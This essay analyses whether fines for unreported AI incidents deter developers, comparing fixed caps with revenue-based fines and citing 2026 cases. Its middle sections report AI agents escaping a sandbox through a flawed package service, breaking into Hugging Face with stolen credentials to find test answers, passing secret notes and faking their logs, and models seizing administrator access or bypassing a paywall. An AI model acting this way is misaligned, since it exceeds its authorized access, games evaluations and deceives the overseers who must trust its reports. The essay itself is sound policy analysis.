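Investors can cost a company more in a day than customers do in a year. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, so every cent off the price would have cost it $9.6 million. A $1 million fine equals about a tenth of a cent per share. Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the sale, some investors cut their estimate of the company's value from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, after it gave out some financial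 details. Those details weren't about safety, and worries about the whole AI sector were also pulling prices down at the time. But an executive who had watched this happen might well hesitate to announce an incident in the same month.

The arithmetic for OpenAI's funding round is similar. A company that raises $15 billion at a 1 percent lower valuation has to give investors about $150 million worth of extra shares. Meta was looking to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares around the time of Anthropic's filing, so a 1 percent lower price could cost it up to $950 million.

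A share sale also makes silence riskier, because investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out something important. Anthropic's prospectus devoted about 94 pages to risks. It described four AI models that had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. One of the models found a stored password, took administrator access to another organization's system and reached an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. A company preparing to sell shares therefore has the most to gain from silence but also the strongest legal reason to disclose, which comes from investors' right to sue rather than from the AI reporting laws.

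### What a delay of a few weeks is worth

Delay is the hardest part of the loss to estimate, but the models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026 give some idea of the scale. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorized in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month while it strengthened its defenses against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes'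 *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

One way to estimate the cost of a lost week is to price the idle computers. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs reached about $10 billion from July to September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). That is about $750 million a week, which covers both training and serving customers. Anthropic must book much of this capacity years ahead, so it pays even when it isn't training. If a paused run used 5 percent of the capacity, the idle computers would cost nearly $40 million a week.

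The true figure is probably much lower, because chips that weren't training a new model could serve paying customers instead. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and moves them to wherever they are most productive. It was also short of capacity that summer, when it paid for $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

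The other way is to count the sales a new model would have brought in. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, citing one unnamed person, links OpenAI's growth to demand for its newer models and its business products. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the growth came from the models. The table shows what a four-week delay would cost if the models accounted for a tenth of the growth or for half.

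| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in revenue from the second to the third quarter of 2026 | $5.4 billion | About $3.3 billion |
| The same rise per week | About $410 million | About $250 million |
| Sales lost in four weeks if new models brought a tenth of the rise | About $165 million | About $100 million |
| Sales lost in four weeks if new models brought half of the rise | About $820 million | About $500 million |

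A developer loses less profit than revenue when sales stop, because serving customers costs money. Even if only a tenth of each dollar were profit, the lower estimates would still imply lost profit of about $16 million for Anthropic and $10 million for OpenAI, ten to sixteen times the Californian cap. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's two-week pause would have cost it about $5 million in profit. Shelving a release could cost more because it lasts longer, although OpenAI could keep selling its existing model, GPT-6 Astra, and would lose only the difference in profit between the two models.

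A delay can do lasting harm if a rival releases something better in the meantime. Anthropic added $6.8 billion to its quarterly revenue in the spring but only $5.4 billion in the summer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. It also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so by this crude measure the weaker models cost Anthropic at most $1.4 billion that quarter. Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

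These figures measure how much a delay costs, not the consequences of reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the pauses and the shelved release themselves. None of the three state laws requires a developer to stop training or postpone a release because it has filed an incident report. A company that would pause as soon as its engineers found the problem loses those weeks whether or not it tells the state.

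Delay therefore counts toward the cost of disclosure only to the extent that a report makes it longer or more likely. Suppose reporting raises the chance of a four-week delay by five percentage points, perhaps because officials start asking questions that the company would rather answer before a launch. With $16 million of profit at stake, that adds $800,000 to the cost of reporting. If the chance of sanction is one in three, the fine plus the concealment loss would have to rise by $1.6 million to offset this, which is more than California can charge.

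How much a developer gains by staying silent also depends on whether it would slow down after an incident without outside pressure. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, whatever the business or political pressure. If he keeps that promise, hiding an incident saves Anthropic no time. Mowshowitz, however, concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A developer that would not slow down voluntarily can gain weeks of sales by hiding an incident, and the state most needs to hear about incidents at that kind of developer.

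### Incidents that cost little to disclose

For many incidents the gain from silence is tiny. The day before it filed its prospectus, Anthropic said that Claude had got around a paywall and collected voter counts from the state of Georgia without human authorization. The counts were public totals, not records of individual voters. Disclosing something like that might take a few days of staff time and lead to an awkward headline. If disclosure costs the company $50,000, a $1 million fine makes reporting cheaper as long as the chance of being fined is above about one in 21. If it costs $200,000, the chance has to be above one in six.

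Even the more serious incidents in the prospectus seem to have done Anthropic little harm with investors. It had planned to sell its shares for between $70 and $78, and after the disclosures it sold them for $83. They opened at $111.50, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). The price might have been higher if no models had escaped, but any discount was too small to distinguish from the other influences on demand.

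A small fine is enough to deter silence about incidents like these, but the state laws cover few of them. No one was injured when Claude bypassed a paywall. The four escapes probably fell outside the state definitions too, since nobody reported an injury and Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight. Most incidents that qualify involve harm, and a company that has to report a death will worry about lawsuits and customers, not staff time.

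The cost of disclosing the exception, a model that deceives its developer, depends on the circumstances. Anthropic already publishes research in which its models sabotage code and assist fraud in controlled tests, and it told investors about behavior "resembling blackmail". A company that does this may lose almost nothing by reporting one more case. But disclosure could cost hundreds of millions of dollars if engineers discover the deception a week before a funding round closes, in a model already on sale to thousands of businesses. The penalty is capped at $1 million in both cases.

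## The odds that silence is punished

The examples so far have simply assumed the odds of sanction, usually one in three or one in ten. For a silent developer to pay a penalty, four things have to happen:

1. The law requires a report of this kind of event (coverage).
2. Somebody outside the company finds out about it (discovery).
3. An authority investigates and brings a case (pursuit).
4. A court orders the company to pay, or the company settles (penalty).

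The chance of a sanction is these four probabilities multiplied together, each one assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Even if each step is 50% likely, the chance of a sanction is only 1 in 16.

| Chance of each step | Odds of sanction | Fine plus concealment loss needed if disclosure costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | $150 million |
| 60% | 13% | $67 million |
| 70% | 24% | $32 million |
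| 80% | 41% | $14 million |
| 90% | 66% | $5 million |

Each step would have to be nearly 98 percent likely for California's $1 million fine alone to get that incident reported.

In practice, the steps aren't equally likely, and one unlikely step can keep the overall odds low even when the others are likely. If coverage, pursuit and penalty each have a 90 percent chance but discovery has only 10 percent, the odds of a sanction are about 7 percent. Making the three likely steps certain raises the odds to 10 percent, while doubling the chance of discovery raises them to nearly 15 percent.

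The table leaves out the chance that a company is exposed but not punished. Including it lowers the fine needed, from $150 million to $80 million with four coin tosses and no concealment loss.

Coverage differs from the other steps because a company that keeps quiet about an event the law doesn't cover has done nothing illegal. Unless its lawyers are sure that an event is reportable, they have to guess how a court would read the statute. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how uncertain that guess can be.

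### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret notes, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

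Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, then announced the breach on July 16. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, as reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). For five days, the public knew that an automated attacker had broken into Hugging Face but not whose agents had done it.

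Discovery in this case depended on the victim noticing the attack and the developer admitting to it. A small charity might never have noticed. Even a victim that notices may see only stolen passwords and strange traffic, which could come from anyone.

### Why California did not require a report

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models, but that would have been reportable only if it had caused death or injury, and nobody reported either. The cyberattack would have counted as a catastrophe only if it had caused more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in property damage. By Hugging Face's count, the agents reached five customer datasets. Even a collapse in Hugging Face's value would not have counted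 toward the $1 billion, because the California Legislature excluded lost equity value from property damage.

The remaining heading covers models that deceive their developer, and it requires no injury. It excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior," meaning deception aimed at getting around the developer's controls or monitoring, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The exclusion applies only to this heading and is narrower than press accounts suggested. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

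Mission Local also reported that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR. A prosecutor could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because the agents deceived the developer during a test that wasn't meant to elicit deception. The prosecutor would still have to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk." OpenAI's lawyers could answer that raiding a website for test answers is far less serious than causing 50 deaths. The prosecutor could reply that the same skills could cause deaths on that scale if used against a hospital or a power grid. No court has ruled on this question.

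Snow's office receives the reports but doesn't bring the lawsuits, so his interpretation of the law doesn't bind the Attorney General or a judge. It still weakens any later case, because a company that hid a similar break-in could argue in court that it had read the statute the same way the state's own emergency office did. A spokesperson for the office later confirmed that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

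Lawmakers chose to leave this gap. An analysis of SB 53 prepared for the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. Scott Wiener believes that his vetoed first bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI opposed that bill, but in August 2026 it asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could break through a third party's security and expose its confidential information. Monitoring would help developers notice such events, but they would report them only if lawmakers also widened the definition of an incident.

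On Snow's reading, OpenAI could have said nothing to the state for a year without committing a reporting failure.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She also called it "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. If no reportable incident has happened, the lack of reports doesn't show whether companies have good reporting procedures. Beginning on January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. Those summaries will give outsiders their first official count, but they will omit any incident that a developer didn't report unless someone else told the office.

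### More than 80 losses of control, and 27 disclosures

The Hugging Face attack prompted a California investigation that produced the only large count of incidents that a developer has kept to itself. When the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, it alleged that the company had acknowledged losing control of autonomous agents in more than 80 cases during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is accurate, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of the cases.

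SB 53 requires reports to the state, not to the public, and only for events that meet its definition. These figures therefore don't give a one-in-three discovery rate or prove that OpenAI broke the law more than 50 times. If the Hugging Face attack fell short of the definition, most of the others probably did too, since they would have needed an injury, enormous damage or an especially alarming deception. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are cases the company itself reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI and the state may also count differently, since one runaway test with hundreds of agents could be one incident or several.

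The ratio does show that a developer can know about many incidents that the public doesn't. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (KPBS, 2026) reports that the total was higher than outside researchers had found on their own. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covers six of the incidents, announced on a single day in September, and a new internal process for reporting safety problems. OpenAI made its disclosures when scrutiny was heaviest, with a break-in in the news and several authorities asking questions, and a company under no scrutiny might have disclosed fewer.

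The count of 80 may be too low because it includes only what OpenAI had noticed, and OpenAI says it missed the largest attack until the victim contacted it. The Associated Press quotes the state's claim that "the true extent of the company's legal violations" is unknown. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand such behavior, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

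Other companies' silence is just as hard to interpret. In July, KQED could name only two developers that had publicly disclosed a failure to contain a model, OpenAI and Anthropic. By September, Meta had disclosed one too.

### Incidents that surface late

Some of OpenAI's incidents took months to become public. Its agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, and the public learned of it in early September, when Reuters linked the company to the incident. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Its complaint lists foreign government databases holding sensitive health information among the attacks that OpenAI and others have identified since the Hugging Face break-in. If that entry refers to the Australian websites, nobody had recognized the access before July. OpenAI said in October that it had notified the affected organizations.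 If Australia was one of them, it was notified between about two weeks and four months after the access.

A delay like this can be legal under the state laws. All three deadlines depend on someone at the company noticing something, so a developer that isn't watching its agents faces no deadline. The reports also normally go to state offices, so a foreign government whose records an AI model has read would learn of it only if the developer volunteered the information or an official passed it on.

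Delay also weakens the later steps, because logs disappear and engineers change jobs. An authority that learns of an incident six months afterward must first establish when the company knew about it, and the evidence for that is in the company's own files.

### Whether the authorities act on what they know

SB 53 lets members of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which gives victims and journalists a way to start a case. But the office must review reports from developers and can choose whether to review reports from the public, so a tip about a hidden incident has lower priority than a report from a company that is already obeying the law. If the office thinks a tip is serious, it still has to persuade the Attorney General to sue, because no one else can seek the penalty.

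The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The framework called for extra safeguards for such models, against behavior like deception and sabotage of safety research, and the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them.

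OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it had not found in its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no case over the model had become public by December 2026.

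The Midas Project's complaint alleged a broken promise, not a missed report, but both violations carry the same $1 million cap and depend on the same prosecutor. The alleged violation was also unusually easy to investigate. OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model, so anybody could compare them, and the accusation appeared within days of the release. A hidden incident leaves no such public documents. A developer estimating its chance of being pursued can't tell whether ten months without a public case mean that the Attorney General's office agreed with OpenAI, had more urgent work or is still looking.

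The Hugging Face case shows that California will pursue a developer when an incident is notorious enough. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, four months after the attack. He asked for a court order, repayment of profits and $2,500 per violation of the state's unfair competition law.

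Even then, he had trouble getting evidence. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups OpenAI allowed to investigate, could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to look into how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. To prove a reporting failure, a prosecutor needs to know what the developer knew and when, and these limits hid that information.

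### No fine so far

By December 2026, no authority had publicly announced a fine for failing to report an AI incident. New York and Illinois could not have imposed one, because their reporting duties start in January 2027. The European Commission had gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models four months earlier, and California's penalties had been available for eleven months.

The absence of fines is weak evidence about the odds. Suppose developers had hidden ten reportable incidents during the year and each had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a fine. There would still be about a 35 percent chance of no fines, even if every case finished within the year, and court cases usually take longer. The record would look the same if the odds were zero or if there had been no violations to punish. A developer deciding today whether to report can't look up how regulators treated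 others, so it has to guess the odds and may guess in its own favor.

### Detection rates for fraud and cartels

Economists' estimates of how often companies get caught for other hidden offenses help to narrow the guess. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied the former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. These companies all had to find new auditors, who had every reason to check their books closely, and investors and regulators were suspicious of them too. If Andersen's clients were about as dishonest as other companies, the extra frauds exposed among them show how many stay hidden elsewhere. For instance, if fraud came to light at 6 percent of the former Andersen clients and 2 percent of similar firms (invented figures), normal scrutiny would be catching about a third of frauds.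 Their actual estimate for normal times is also close to a third, which they treat as an upper limit because even the heavy scrutiny of Andersen's clients probably missed some frauds.

Economists have estimated the chance of catching cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices, from how long they lasted before the authorities caught them. If the chance of being caught is the same every year, cartels that last about seven years on average face a chance of roughly one in seven each year. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard applied a statistical model of this kind to American federal cases in *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught* (1991) and estimated an annual chance of at most 13 to 17 percent. Emmanuel Combe, Constance Monnier and Renaud Legal used a similar method on cartels punished by the European Commission in *Cartels: The Probability of Getting Caught in the European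 Union* (2008) and estimated about 13 percent. Both estimates are upper limits because the samples contain only cartels that were eventually caught.

The cartel figures may look lower than the fraud figure only because they are annual rates. At 13 percent a year, a cartel that runs for five years has about an even chance of being caught.

Hiding an AI incident is not much like running a cartel or an accounting fraud. A cartel has to keep meeting and a fraud has to keep producing false accounts, so both create new evidence every year. An AI incident may be over in an afternoon, after which the company only has to keep quiet. Cartels also have several members, any of which can confess in return for leniency, and listed companies have outside auditors. On the other hand, a handful of AI developers get far more attention from journalists and researchers than ordinary listed companies do. In 2026,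 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and they may also be willing to talk about an incident. If a developer's model attacks somebody else, the victim may notice, whereas a cartel's customers often don't know they are overpaying.

The estimates also measure different steps in the chain. Dyck, Morse and Zingales measured only discovery, meaning whether a fraud came to light. The cartel studies used cases that the authorities had already pursued. Coverage is close to certain in both fields because the offense is well defined, but it may be the least likely step for AI incidents.

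Suppose a model deceives its developer inside the laboratory, and the company's lawyers think there is an even chance that a court would call the event reportable. Assume a one in three chance of discovery, based on the fraud estimate, which is high for a case with no victim and no outside auditor. If there is then an even chance that the authorities pursue the case, and an even chance that pursuit leads to a penalty, the overall chance of a penalty is 1 in 24. If disclosure would cost $10 million, the fine plus the concealment loss would have to reach $230 million to deter silence. Suppose instead that a model helps to cause a death in a hospital. The lawyers estimate a 90 percent chance that the event is reportable, 80 percent for discovery, 80 percent for pursuit and 70 percent for a penalty. The overall chance is then about 40 percent, and the required total is about $15 million for the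 same disclosure cost. All of these inputs except the fraud estimate are guesses, and a developer's own guesses could easily be lower.

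## Fixed caps per violation compared with fines based on revenue

When the odds of sanction are as low as 1 in 24, a fine has to be enormous to make a developer report a costly incident. How large it can get depends on how the legislature writes the maximum, and there are four common designs:

1. A *fixed cap* sets one dollar figure for every violation, like California's $1 million.
2. A *rising cap* goes up with each further offense, as in New York and Illinois, or with each day that the offense continues.
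3. A *percentage of turnover* is the EU's revenue-based fine, with a maximum of 3 percent in the AI Act.
4. A *multiple of the gain* depends on what the offender made by breaking the law. The US alternative fines statute, 18 U.S.C. 3571(d), lets a federal judge fine a convicted offender up to twice the gross gain or twice the gross loss to others, whichever is greater. It covers federal crimes, so no state could use it against a developer that missed an AI incident report.

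The table shows, for three firms, the maximum penalty for one missed report under each design. The smallest firm has $500 million in revenue, the states' threshold, and the largest has $47 billion, Anthropic's run rate in May 2026.

| Design | $500 million in revenue | $10 billion | $47 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Rising cap, later violation | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
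| $1,000 a day, after one year | $365,000 | $365,000 | $365,000 |
| 3 percent of turnover | $15 million | $300 million | $1.41 billion |
| Twice the gain, if silence saves $10 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Twice the gain, if silence saves one day's revenue | $2.7 million | $55 million | $258 million |

New York and Illinois charge this daily rate for a missing disclosure statement. If they applied it to incident reports, a developer would have to go almost three years without reporting to owe $1 million. One advantage of a daily charge over the other designs is that a firm that has already missed the deadline saves money by reporting sooner.

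A high enough fixed cap can exceed a fine based on revenue. New York's legislature first passed caps of $10 million and $30 million, and the higher one is more than 3 percent of revenue for any firm with revenue under $1 billion. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) calls the stakes under the later, reduced caps "modest".

The percentage row overstates how much a fast-growing company could be fined, because the AI Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year. Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion in 2026, but its 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, so the Commission could fine it at most about $138 million in 2026.

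If the chance of sanction is one in ten and there is no concealment loss, a full fine of 3 percent of revenue is enough to make firms report incidents that cost up to $1.7 million to disclose for the smallest firm, $33 million for the middle one and $157 million for the largest. Each amount is a little over one day's revenue for that firm. Under California's cap, the limit is about $111,000.

If the fine is a multiple of what a firm gains by staying silent, the firm's size doesn't affect whether the fine deters it. Suppose the fine is twice the gain and a sanctioned firm also loses the gain itself. The firm then reports whenever the chance of sanction is at least one in three, whether disclosure would cost it $100,000 or $100 million. If the chance is one in ten, it stays silent in both cases, because the fine would have to be nine times the gain to deter it.

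### How many violations one silence makes

The maximum fine under a cap per violation depends on how violations are counted. Under the state laws, one unreported incident most naturally counts as one violation, but a prosecutor could argue for more. Suppose SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI had told nobody. If a court counted one missed report as one violation, the maximum fine would be $1 million. Counting each of the five customer datasets that the agents reached would raise the maximum to $5 million. Counting each of the 700 agents that joined the attack would raise it to $700 million, more than twice the 3 percent maximum for a firm with $10 billion in revenue. That last count is far-fetched, since the law requires a report on each incident, not on each agent.

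Under other laws, a small penalty per violation can add up when many violations are counted. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI under its unfair competition law, so 400 violations would come to $1 million.

The count also matters when a developer hides several incidents. If a developer reported none of its 50 reportable incidents, California could seek up to $50 million and New York up to $148 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other 49. But if New York's courts treated a violation as a repeat only after an earlier judgment, the maximum there would also be $50 million. The higher cap would then do little to deter a developer that has hidden one incident without being caught, because it would face the same $1 million maximum for hiding the next.

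Legislators could make each day after the deadline a separate violation. At $1 million a day, failing to report for 90 days would cost a company up to $90 million, the amount needed to deter it from hiding a $10 million incident when the chance of sanction is one in ten. Without a clear rule for counting violations, a fixed cap loses some of its predictability, which people usually cite as its main advantage.

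### Size, time and unrelated business

A fine based on revenue suits incidents that put a share of the firm's sales at risk, because the fine then grows with the gain from not reporting. When reporting would take only a few days of lawyers' time, though, such a fine has a far higher maximum for large firms than is needed to deter them.

A cap set as a percentage of revenue also keeps its value as companies grow and prices rise. California's $1 million cap equals about 0.26 percent of Anthropic's 2024 revenue, 0.02 percent of its 2025 revenue and 0.0015 percent of its annualized revenue in the summer of 2026. Even for a company that never grew, inflation of 3 percent a year would cut the cap's real value by about a quarter in ten years. A legislature can raise a fixed cap, but New York's lawmakers lowered theirs within months.

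People who prefer a fixed cap can reply that a late report is the same offense whoever files it. With a fixed cap, a company and its insurers know the maximum fine in advance, as long as they know the number of violations. The fine also doesn't depend on business unrelated to AI. At its recent pace of sales, Alphabet would face a maximum fine of about $15 billion for hiding an incident if the limit were 3 percent of revenue, compared with about $2 billion for Anthropic. Most of the difference comes from Alphabet's advertising.

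### Distortions from antitrust fines

Antitrust authorities have based fines on revenue for much longer than AI regulators have. The European Commission starts from up to 30 percent of a cartel member's sales in the affected market, adds an amount for deterrence, and caps the fine at 10 percent of the firm's worldwide turnover. Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, identify three distortions caused by such rules.

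One problem with fines based on revenue is the "Alphabet problem": a maximum based on total turnover exposes diversified firms to larger fines than specialized firms for the same offense. The paper sharply questions why it should. Firms might also stay out of new markets to keep their fines down, though the paper considers this unlikely to happen often.

Fines based on revenue can also raise prices. Suppose that at price *P* a cartel's customers buy *100 − P* units, and each unit costs 30 to make. The cartel's most profitable price is 65. Now suppose it expects a 40 percent chance of a fine equal to 30 percent of its revenue. It then expects to keep an average of 88 cents of each dollar of sales, while its costs stay the same, so it does better to raise its price to about 67 and sell fewer units. Customers lose 11 percent of the benefit they would have had at 65. A fine based on profits would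 leave the price at 65, because the price that maximizes profit also maximizes any fixed share of profit.

This matters much less for incident reports. A developer that hides an incident isn't fixing prices, and the effect on its prices would be tiny anyway. A 3 percent fine with a one-in-ten chance of being imposed takes an expected 0.3 cents off each dollar of sales, which raises the price in the same example from 65 to about 65.05.

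The remaining distortion comes from differences in profit margins. Among firms that the European Commission had convicted, Bageri and colleagues found that revenue ranged from 5.8 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass to 117.4 times profit at Panasonic. Two cartel members that made the same illegal profit could therefore face fines that differ by a factor of 20. Similarly, one AI developer might sell only its own models at a high margin, while another also sold hardware at almost no profit. If each saved $10 million by not reporting an incident, the second could owe a far larger fine because of its hardware revenue.

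The paper favors removing caps altogether. If that is politically impossible, it proposes tying the cap to the cartel's profits or its customers' losses, as American law does by limiting a firm's fine to the greatest of $100 million, twice the gain and twice the loss. It argues that economists can now estimate illegal profits with reasonable confidence, as they regularly do in damages cases.

Estimating what a developer gained from silence would be harder than estimating a cartel's profit, because the gain is a loss the developer avoided rather than money made on actual sales. On the earlier assumptions, a four-week delay could cost Anthropic about $16 million to $82 million in profit. The alternative fines statute lets a judge set the calculation aside when it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing, and a fivefold difference between estimates would give a judge reason to do so. A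 fine based on a percentage of revenue from AI models alone might be a more workable compromise. It would exclude Alphabet's advertising revenue, though accountants would struggle to work out how much of a search engine's revenue to attribute to a model built into it.

Bageri and colleagues also mention an argument for low fines. If the authority makes mistakes and firms can't predict whether it will treat their conduct as harmful, a large fine may deter harmless activity. In some models the best fine is then zero. They don't think this argument applies to outright price-fixing, which is always harmful. It is stronger for a law whose definition depends on words like "materially increased", although a developer that misjudges the definition and files an unnecessary report does little harm.

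### When a fine works like a price

Another argument for percentages is that companies may treat a small, known fine as a fee for breaking the law. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the most commonly cited evidence, a 20-week study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six centers, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. The six centers withdrew the fine at the start of week 17.

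| Average late pickups per center per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centers without it | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Lateness doubled, and it didn't fall again when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that the fine changed what parents believed would happen if they came late. The contract with the center gave closing time as four o'clock but didn't specify a penalty for lateness, so parents might have feared that the center would expel a child who was often picked up late. Once the center announced a fine of 10 shekels, they had reason to believe it would do nothing worse, and removing the fine didn't bring back the old fear. Other readers of the study stress guilt, and think the fine turned a favor from the teacher into a service that parents could buy.

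Either explanation could apply to a company. A developer that didn't know what a state would do about a hidden incident might imagine something severe, and seeing "$1 million" in a statute could reassure it. That reassurance would be mistaken in California, which sued OpenAI under other laws after the Hugging Face attack. The second explanation fits engineers better than companies. An engineer who feels obliged to tell the authorities may feel less obliged once managers describe the fine as a business cost.

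However, the experiment is a weak guide to how AI developers would behave. The fine was small compared with other local fines, such as 75 shekels for illegal parking and 1,000 for running a red light. Late parents were certain to be caught, but a developer that doesn't report an incident may not be. The parents also dealt with the same teachers every day, and their guilt or fear came from that relationship. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they suggest that no parent would come late if the fine were very large.

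The result may not be robust even for parents. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. The fine reduced how late people expected to be and didn't change their moral judgment of lateness. Answers about an imaginary day-care center are weaker evidence than the behavior of real parents, so the survey doesn't overturn the original finding, but it is a reason not to base a theory of corporate fines on a study of ten day-care centers.

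The economic model treats every fine as a price, which deters violations if it is high enough. A fine set as a percentage of turnover is also a price, but it rises with the company's revenue. As in the day-care study, a fine can also remove other reasons for obeying the law, so a very low fine may lead to less reporting than no fine.

### What European regulators charge for late notification

The EU has had high maximum fines for late reports since 2018. Its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data. Failure to notify is one of the less severe infringements. The Chartered Governance Institute gives the maximum fine for these as €10 million or 2 percent of global turnover, whichever is greater, and for severe infringements as €20 million or 4 percent.

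In the first big case, a bug in Twitter's Android app made some users' protected posts public, affecting at least 88,726 people in Europe. Twitter's American parent recognized a possible breach on January 3, 2019, but its staff skipped a step in their procedure, so the Irish subsidiary that had to notify the regulator learned of it only on January 7. The subsidiary reported it the next day. Ireland's privacy regulator decided that the subsidiary should have known by January 3, which made the report about two days late, and fined it $500,000, or about €450,000, for the delay and for poor records (Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)*).

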